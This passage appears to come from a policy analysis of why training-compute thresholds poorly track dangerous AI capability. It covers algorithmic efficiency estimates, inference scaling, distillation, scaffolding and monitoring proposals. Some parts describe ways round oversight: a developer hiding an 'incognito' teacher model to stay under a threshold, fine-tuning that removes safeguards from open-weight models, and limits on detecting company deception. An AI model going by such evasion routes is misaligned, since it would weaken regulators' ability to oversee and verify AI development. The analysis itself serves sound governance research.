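Even an accurate test of hacking ability doesn't measure how much damage a model will do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit. The same ability is much more dangerous to a hospital with outdated software than to a bank with a large security team.

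Attackers and defenders can use the same skills. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can fix flaws before releasing software, but they warn that attackers could have the advantage at first. When they wrote, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws Anthropic had found.

Accidents make the relation between capability and harm even less certain. People rely more on a more capable model, so its mistakes can do more damage, but it may also make fewer of them. Heim and Koessler say there is not enough data to tell which effect is larger.

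Access to a model can also change quickly. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because its capabilities had increased so much. Less than three months later, the company released a public model of the same class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Some of those safeguards were removed in Mythos 5, which was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

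Safeguards can also change after release. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to block about 85 percent fewer queries, because they had stopped too many harmless ones. Fable 5 still refused work that could also be used for harm in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as one underlying model too. Anyone can use Fable, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks. If a Fable user submits a similar task and the safeguards flag it, the answer normally comes from Opus 4.8, which scored 16.6 percent on the test according to Epoch AI. The tasks may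 have changed between the two results, but the difference is still large for products with the same training compute.

A compute threshold would treat Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same. That is right for rules on protecting a model from theft, because a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. It makes less sense for rules on who may use the model, because a member of the public can do much less harm with Fable as long as the safeguards work.

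## How the compute needed for a given capability falls over time

Developers need less training compute each year to reach a given capability, because their methods and data keep improving. Most estimates put the yearly reduction between about twofold and tenfold, and one is as high as sixtyfold. The largest training runs have also grown about fivefold a year. Together, these trends quickly make a fixed threshold outdated.

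### A formula for the decline

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. If it continues at a steady rate, the compute needed after t years is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

C0 is the compute needed at the start, and g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If g is 3, a developer needs a third of the original compute after one year and a ninth after two. Some studies report a halving time instead. A halving time of h months means g = 2^(12/h), so if the compute needed halves every six months, g is 4.

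Treaty negotiators would also want to know how long a limit will hold. The time until the requirement falls from C0 to a limit L is:

t = log(C0 / L) / log(g)

For example, an ability that needs ten times the compute limit today would fall within the limit after 2.1 years if the compute needed drops by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), and after one year if it drops by a factor of 10 (g = 10).

The formula uses the same g for every capability and every size of training run. In practice g seems to depend on both, which is one reason the estimates disagree.

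### The 2024 estimate

Most later work starts from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers used a version of the scaling law with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, and let each parameter and token count for more over time. They then estimated the rate of improvement that best fitted the models' results. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that they found the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This gives a g of 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. People often round g to 3.

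The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If developers with more compute also had better methods, the statistical analysis could fail to separate the two effects correctly. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Updated data also widened the interval for g to between 1.5 and 64, although the central estimate stayed at 3.

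### Retraining older designs

A more direct approach is to train old and new designs side by side. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small language models, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made a small modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one with an older design, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

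The gain from switching designs was much larger in bigger training runs. The older design, the LSTM, reads a text one token at a time. Most language models now use the newer one, the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023, and estimated that compute efficiency had improved 3,360 times in total since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year.

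Two changes account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, assuming that developers had followed the older advice on that balance. These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP.

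If the finding is right, it changes what g means for a treaty. Suppose an ability needs 10^25 FLOP with an old design, and a better design lowers that requirement once. The new design's advantage over the old one grows as developers train larger models, but the compute needed for the original ability doesn't fall again until someone finds another improvement. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which measured progress for the same series of models is 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs and zero compared with ordinary transformers. Part of the 2.1 therefore comes from growth in the size of training runs. The requirement for a fixed ability may fall in a few large steps, which would be harder to plan for than a steady decline.

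Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also trained small models, but varied the data as well as the design. They trained combinations of one published design and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. At the largest size, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

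This is the lowest of the main estimates, and probably too low for large models. Some design changes help only at larger scales, and Patel and Han left out synthetic data and post-training. Their tests were also fairly easy. On the other hand, they suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. The better datasets are public, which matters for a treaty because developers with very little compute can use them too.

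### Estimates from test scores

Other researchers compare the models that developers have released. These comparisons cover much larger training runs, but the researchers have to rely on outside estimates of compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

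The constant k is the rate at which capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the model's methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models within each of three Llama families from Meta, which kept b the same, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

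The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 family alone would give a yearly factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 alone would give 20, and the range across all the families is 1 to 50. The central estimate rises to 9 if it is based on the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that had reached the score with the least compute so far, and used a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The factor by which it fell each year ranged from about 2 at one score to about 30,000 at another. The median was 16, and a weighted average was 57, which Scher rounds to 60. Scher's forecast for the following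 year was lower, at 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Commenters on the post objected that the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. One suspected that the average of 60 came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which made later models look better by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable. Even so, the commenter expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

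### Why the estimates differ

The studies partly disagree because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly anyone can match an existing model with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a developer catching up knows the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's outputs. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for this reason. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, whereas Scher's models also benefited from newer post-training methods.

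The estimated rate of progress also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithmic progress look small, because early models could reach it with a little more compute. Early models might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard target, so nearly all of the improvement seems to come from better methods. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

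Some estimates agree more closely than they should, given that they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures for the halving time: 8 months for training compute, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7.5 months from the price of running models. Tadepalli pools four estimates to get a g of about 2.5, but half of the weight goes to the cost of running models. That suits the question Tadepalli is asking, but it means 2.5 is not the best figure for a treaty on training.

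Ho's own best guess, in the article for Epoch AI, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Ho finds even this a little hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a yearly factor of 10 would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not that different. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain much of the difference, but Ho is not convinced that they are enough to explain all of it.

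A treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to consider catch-up, because the ability is just as dangerous when someone reaches it by copying a method as by inventing one. The best evidence on catch-up is also the noisiest. A g of 3 is a reasonable cautious assumption for planning, but a treaty would also need to work if g were 10.

### Three years at different rates

If a capability needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 and the requirement falls threefold each year, it needs 10^25 / 27, or about 4×10^23 FLOP, in December 2026. About 30 H100 chips could do that in a year, and a cluster of that size is far too small to find from outside.

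The 2024 study's halving time of 8.4 months gives a similar answer. The requirement halves about 4.3 times in three years, so it falls by a factor of 19.5 to about 5×10^23 FLOP. The study's confidence interval gives a range of 4×10^22 to 1.7×10^24 FLOP. The top of this range is above the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and the bottom is one twenty-fifth of that ceiling.

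The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates. It leaves out Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 because that rate partly reflects growth in the size of training runs.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | FLOP needed after three years, starting from 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 2.6×10^24 |
| The 2024 study | 2.7 | 5×10^23 |
| The 2024 study, rounded | 3 | 4×10^23 |
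| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scale | 6 | 5×10^22 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 1×10^22 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 2×10^21 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 5×10^19 |

Barnett cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 8,000 after three.

The last row's total of 5×10^19 operations is not a believable forecast. A single H100 could perform that many in about a day and a half, and the total is about a fortieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-2. Scher's fastest rates come from very short periods. The factor of 30,000, for example, comes from models released within seven months of each other. The first model to reach a score may have used far more compute than it needed. The next few can quickly cut that excess, but later models can't repeat the reduction. Distillation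 from a stronger model can also greatly reduce the compute needed, but a similar reduction may not be possible every year. Some newer models score better partly because they use more compute when they run, which the training total doesn't include.

These objections apply less to forecasts of about a year. A regulator could reasonably worry that the compute needed for a new ability will fall 20-fold in the first year, while expecting the decline to slow after that.

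### How fast the largest runs have grown

The compute used for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

This is an average since 2020, so it doesn't show whether growth has recently slowed. The leading developers have not published the compute used for their largest models of 2026. A rough outside estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is 10^27 FLOP, which would be only twice the figure for Grok 4, released in 2025. But Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend.

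Growth in training compute may slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose duration has grown 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. Growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the largest runs can keep growing fivefold a year only by taking up an ever larger share of the supply.

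### One number, two errors

Suppose the largest training run in December 2023 used 10^25 FLOP, and that this was also the least compute that could produce a certain dangerous ability. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then have both identified the most advanced models and covered every model with that ability. The next table shows what happens if, each year, the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold and the compute needed for the ability falls to a third.

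| December | Largest run | Compute needed for the ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1×10^25 | 1×10^25 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5×10^25 | 3×10^24 | 15 |
| 2025 | 2.5×10^26 | 1.1×10^24 | 225 |
| 2026 | 1.3×10^27 | 4×10^23 | 3,400 |

If the largest runs grow by a factor of f each year, the ratio after t years is (f × g)^t. Even if f and g were both only 2, the ratio would be 64 after three years.

By 2026, the largest run in this example is more than 100 times the threshold. The threshold covers every model between 10^25 and about 10^27 FLOP, although most are no longer close to the frontier. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a single site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center now has the computing capacity of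 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 10^25 operations in less than five hours.

The threshold also misses every model with the dangerous ability that used between 4×10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Some models below the threshold already have high general ability. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold. It was one of only two models in Scher's main analysis to score 65 or more on the benchmark index. A high general score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the threshold gives no reason to test it.

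The two purposes therefore require opposite corrections, about fivefold up or threefold down each year, and each correction makes the other problem worse. If a regulator raised the threshold to 10^27, a developer could reproduce the 2023 capability with less than a two-thousandth of that compute. If the regulator lowered it to 4×10^23, it would cover training runs that use a hundredth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At the price Heim and Koessler used, a run of that size would cost less than $300,000, so the rule would no longer exempt most small firms and universities. If the regulator left the threshold unchanged, both problems would grow.

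Lowering the limit correctly is also harder than raising it. Regulators can track the largest training runs if developers report them, but to lower the limit as a dangerous ability comes to need less compute, they need to know g for that ability. Estimates of g for general ability already differ by more than a factor of ten. If a treaty scheduled a threefold cut every year but the compute needed actually fell tenfold every year, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years.

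### Whether a treaty could slow the decline

Governments could also try to reduce g. Barnett thinks some restrictions on AI research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. States could keep track of the researchers able to advance the field and interview them regularly. Barnett notes that there are currently few such researchers, so a secret program that recruited them might be noticeable. However, inspectors would struggle to show that a state had no classified research, and restrictions on people would do much less if AI systems could do the research.

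A cap on training compute might slow algorithmic progress even without rules on research. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it would if most gains depend on scale, because developers would find it harder to discover such improvements and to benefit from them. Patel and Han's results are less encouraging, since researchers can find much better data through small experiments that no proposed cap would forbid. They relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do a lot of this work.

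If AI does speed up research in this way, the compute needed for a given capability will fall faster than it has in the past. Tadepalli modeled whether such a speed-up could sustain itself with no growth in computing power, and it did in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the data are too weak. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI becomes more efficient.

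### How long the largest runs stay ahead

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the largest runs still tend to reach new capabilities first, which gives governments some time before smaller models catch up. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support this, because developers with the most compute gain the most from improvements that depend on scale.

The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people despite its size, and GPT-5 then broke the company's pattern of ever larger training runs, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Still, GPT-5's run was within a factor of ten of the largest, so a threshold set somewhat below the frontier would have covered both models.

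The best recent evidence on how long such a lead lasts compares closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on a general index of capability since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a wider gap for cyber capabilities, at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder to train for.

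Mythos Preview's success at writing exploits for Firefox became public in April 2026. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This is easier than finding a flaw without help, because the fix shows where the flaw is. But attackers can use GLM 5.3 without Anthropic's permission, which they would need for Mythos Preview.

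These lags don't measure how much compute the later models needed, because an open-weight model can be very large too. If an open-weight model matched a closed one after six or seven months with a tenth of the training compute, g would be between 50 and 100, near or above the top of the published range. If it used just as much compute, the lag would give no estimate of g.

A fixed threshold can keep working for some time for an ability that first appears in a very large run. Suppose Mythos Preview's hacking ability required 10^27 FLOP in April 2026. If the requirement fell threefold each year, it would reach 10^26 in the spring of 2028 and 10^25 in the middle of 2030. If it fell tenfold each year, it would reach those levels in the spring of 2027 and the spring of 2028. All these dates would be earlier if Anthropic used more compute than the ability required, as developers often do with the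 first model to show an ability.

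## Capability gained outside the counted training run

A model can become much more capable while its training compute barely changes. Its developer or users can let it reason for longer, train it further with reinforcement learning, train it on a stronger model's outputs, or give it tools and other AI agents to work with. The European rules count the reinforcement learning, but not the training of the stronger model or anything that happens after the finished model is in use.

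### Longer reasoning

Inference compute is the operations a trained model performs when it runs. A model that writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer uses far more inference compute than one that answers at once. A user can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. If the model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Repeated attempts only help if someone can tell which one succeeded, which is one reason the gains are largest in mathematics and programming.

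Running a model takes little compute compared with training it. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. A thousand attempts of 50,000 tokens each take about 10^19 FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much but a millionth of the compute for a training run at the European threshold. One H100 chip at 40 percent utilization could run all thousand attempts in about seven hours.

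Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 2.8 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 6×10^26 FLOP. That is well above both the European and the American thresholds.

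*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives similar figures but with clearer limits. For most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute has about the same effect as using 100 times the training compute, and further increases add little. In mathematics and coding, increasing inference compute by five to six orders of magnitude can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. Five times is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, almost exactly Ord's figure. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that most of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

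Ord also expects the gains from extra inference compute to plateau. In early 2025, a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not have made good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. But developers were quickly raising this limit, and OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini.

### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

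Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so it is part of training. This section covers it because a small amount can have a large effect.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models used to be trained with about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reinforcement learning methods that teach a model to reason at length. These methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million did before. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate, because the data are limited and the size of the effect depends on the benchmark.

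This helps explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding, although it probably used less training compute. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to follow OpenAI's earlier trend. OpenAI may still have used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because the total includes experiments that don't count toward the final run.

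Other leading models show the same pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3, used less than three times its training compute. By Belfield's figure for GPT-4, those models used less than 6×10^25 FLOP, which is under the American threshold of 10^26.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has probably grown a lot since then. For DeepSeek's R1, all post-training together already came to about 20 percent. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months if pre-training compute stayed constant. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year. The leading developers have published too little about their 2026 models to show what the share is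 now.

The European count includes post-training but gives it very little weight. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training and improves the model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If another company did the same to an existing model, the added compute would be far below the one-third threshold for creating a new model. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether Executive Order 14110 counted fine-tuning at all, and they recommended counting it once it exceeded 15 percent of the original compute, which would also have excluded Epoch AI's example.

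The problem should shrink as reinforcement learning grows. If it takes half of a model's training compute, the total will reflect it much better.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Suppose a teacher model uses 200 billion parameters per token and writes a trillion tokens, which takes 4×10^23 FLOP. Training a 10-billion-parameter "student" model on those tokens takes another 6×10^22. Together these come to less than 0.5% of the 10^26 FLOP or more that a leading teacher might have needed for its own training, which is not counted toward the student's total.

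Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to about ten. In one of their examples, a reinforcement learning agent trained with several specialized teachers needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and its final performance was 42 percent higher.

Erben and colleagues describe a language model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after further training on high-quality synthetic data. The further training used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. Gains on one test can overstate the general effect, since small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects. But these measurements predate the models available in 2026 to generate such data, so the compute savings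 could now be larger.

A developer could deliberately use distillation to avoid a threshold by training a teacher model above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a student model that stays below. Pistillo and Villalobos call the teacher an "incognito" model. This fails if regulators also check models that a company uses only internally. But according to Ansari's study of hardware mechanisms, the current European, American and British approaches include no independent technical way to verify that a developer did not use distillation to stay under a threshold.

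Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. The rules could apply to a student model whenever its teacher is above the compute threshold, or the threshold could be ten times lower for students. The first remedy would cover even very small and harmless students. The second assumes that learning from a teacher will keep reducing training compute by a factor of about ten. Both require a regulator to know which model was the teacher.

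Distillation can also make the gains from longer reasoning permanent. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go this way. Ord thinks the same loop might produce very rapid progress in language models, though it is harder to apply where nobody can easily check the answers.

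### Tools and teams around a fixed model

The software around a model determines what it can remember, which programs it can run and whether it can hand work to other agents. Changing this software involves no training, so such changes don't count toward any training threshold.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows how much the software can matter. The model plays simple turn-based games without being told the rules or goal, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with human players. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Its training compute was the same in both cases.

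In the standard setup, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* fully compares the two setups for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
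|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Very high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |

In the standard setup, the score rose as the reasoning setting increased from low to maximum, but the last steps added less than the first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such leveling off as typical. The adapted setup made a much bigger difference than the reasoning setting. It also used less compute, needing 49 percent fewer tokens on the games that both setups solved.

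The adapted setup may have added an ability, or it may have only revealed one the model already had. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a test that discards it may understate what they can do. Either way, a regulator can't tell from the training compute which of the two scores a user will get.

Astra was more capable when it could run code. It wrote its own tools for each game, such as a route finder for a maze and a program that predicted the movements of patrols. These tools did part of the work on an ordinary processor, so a token count would not include that part.

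A team of agents can split a task into parts, work on them at the same time and check each other's results. Inference compute grows with the number of agents, so 100 agents use about 100 times as much as one working for the same period. The gain in capability is harder to measure. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents playing alone, and a fair comparison would give a single agent the same total compute as the team.

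### Whether a strong base model is still necessary

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that all these methods need a strong model to start from. If strong models still take a lot of training compute, a threshold limits what the methods can add.

The claim that later gains depend on a capable base model is strongest for reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds has little to learn from. But the minimum size may be low. Erben and colleagues cite research that found reasoning improved across a broader range of tests at around 1.6 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold. Nobody has shown that a model this small can become dangerous, but its size would not rule out useful reasoning.

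For longer reasoning, the reply is right in principle, because extra attempts help a weak model little. If its chance of success is one in a million, 100 attempts raise it only to about one in 10,000. But to cover every model that inference could lift to the level of 10^25 FLOP, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 10^23, or to between 10^21 and 10^22 for mathematics and coding. That lower range includes GPT-2, which Belfield puts at 2×10^21. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 at the end of 2024, and even more above 10^22. A threshold that low would no longer single out a few models for closer study.

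The reply fails for distillation because the student's compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher, the stronger model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that distillation "decouples deployment capabilities from the original training run". A treaty ceiling on all training would eventually limit teachers too, but anyone can already download Llama 3.1 405B, a potential teacher trained with 38 times as much compute as the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

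The evidence on tools is mixed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of similar changes on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, far below the nearly perfect scores that GPT-6 Astra later reached on a different set. Astra clearly made better use of its memory, but this doesn't prove that it needed more training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed for either model.

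The ARC-AGI-3 contest provides contrary evidence. After a round that ended on 30 June, ARC Prize gave its first milestone award to Tufa Labs, whose system combined a small open-source language model with the ability to write and run Python code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs then won the final contest with 72.56 percent and that all the winning systems can run offline. That score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's in the standard setup, though the two results come from different competitions with different rules, and Tufa Labs designed its system for this one test. Still, a weak model with good tools can apparently do very well on a narrow task. The reply therefore holds for broad ability but not for narrow abilities, and some dangerous abilities, such as writing exploits for one kind of software, are narrow.

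### Why adding inference to the count is difficult

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance, because developers can trade it against training. This is hard to build into a threshold, because a threshold classifies a model and inference compute depends on how the model is used. Ord describes the present approach as regulating dangerous objects, and thinks regulating dangerous uses would be a different and harder task.

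One customer might use 10^14 FLOP to get a recipe while another uses 10^19 on a software flaw, both with the same model. If the law counted the largest request, one customer could push a model over the threshold long after its release. The threshold would then lose one of its main advantages, which is that a developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross it.

Adding up the compute used for all requests would mostly measure how popular a model is. If people asked a model for ten billion short answers a day, at 10^14 FLOP each, it would use 10^24 FLOP daily and reach the European threshold in ten days, even if it could do nothing dangerous. The thousand long attempts at a single hard problem would barely change that total.

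It is also hard to say where one use ends. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that several parties can run parts of a task in parallel, and that one agent can store results for another to pick up later. The second agent may have no indication that the results came from an earlier run. Some agents also keep learning while they work, which makes inference harder to distinguish from training.

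More inference compute does not always mean greater ability. GPT-6 Astra scored higher in the adapted setup with about half the tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score with a sixth of the output tokens. A rule based on inference compute would have treated the weaker setups as more dangerous.

The compute needed for inference provides some protection. If an ability needs 100 times the usual inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Ord adds that a stolen or downloaded model is less useful if running it is expensive. These limits matter for harms that require millions of copies, but much less for a single cyberattack. But inference is easier to spread over many data centers than training is, so inspectors who watch only the largest sites could miss it.

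### Proposals to govern inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into training compute and adding it to the model's total. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP for inference. If a developer raised this to 10^14 FLOP, the model would count as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP and would exceed the European threshold.

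The baseline for normal inference compute needs more work. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but their figure of 10^11 FLOP is roughly what a model of that size needs for one token. An ordinary 500-token answer would therefore use about 500 times the baseline. They also acknowledge that regulators would struggle to monitor inference across hundreds of models.

Ord considers a threshold with two levels. It would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower level, such as 10^24, if post-training had taught them to benefit from long reasoning. This would avoid the need to measure individual uses, since the developer knows what kind of post-training it did. But reasoning training is now so common that the lower level might become the threshold for most models, and Ord accepts that the rule would be more complex and less clear-cut.

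Another approach is to audit the company instead of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a company's safety practices as a whole, including models it uses only internally and how it allocates its compute. Auditors with that access could find an unreleased teacher model. But the two highest of the four proposed levels of assurance are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

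*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) found no duties on inference under the EU AI Act's threshold, the revoked Executive Order 14110 or the UK's voluntary approach, though it did not cover the newer laws in California and New York. It also assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting how people use models. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the basic technology commercially. For example, providers count reasoning tokens for billing, and they can identify customers, limit the rate of requests, restrict an agent's tools and suspend a deployment.

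A national regulator could build on these systems fairly soon for models that companies run on their own servers. The systems give much less control over open-weight models that people run themselves, and users can remove built-in restrictions by fine-tuning. A treaty is harder to enforce because the party running the model may be a government that wants to cheat. Ansari rated none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show which model produced an answer without revealing its parameters, but Ansari places them among the mechanisms that need roughly five to ten more years of research.

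## Thresholds that move with the frontier

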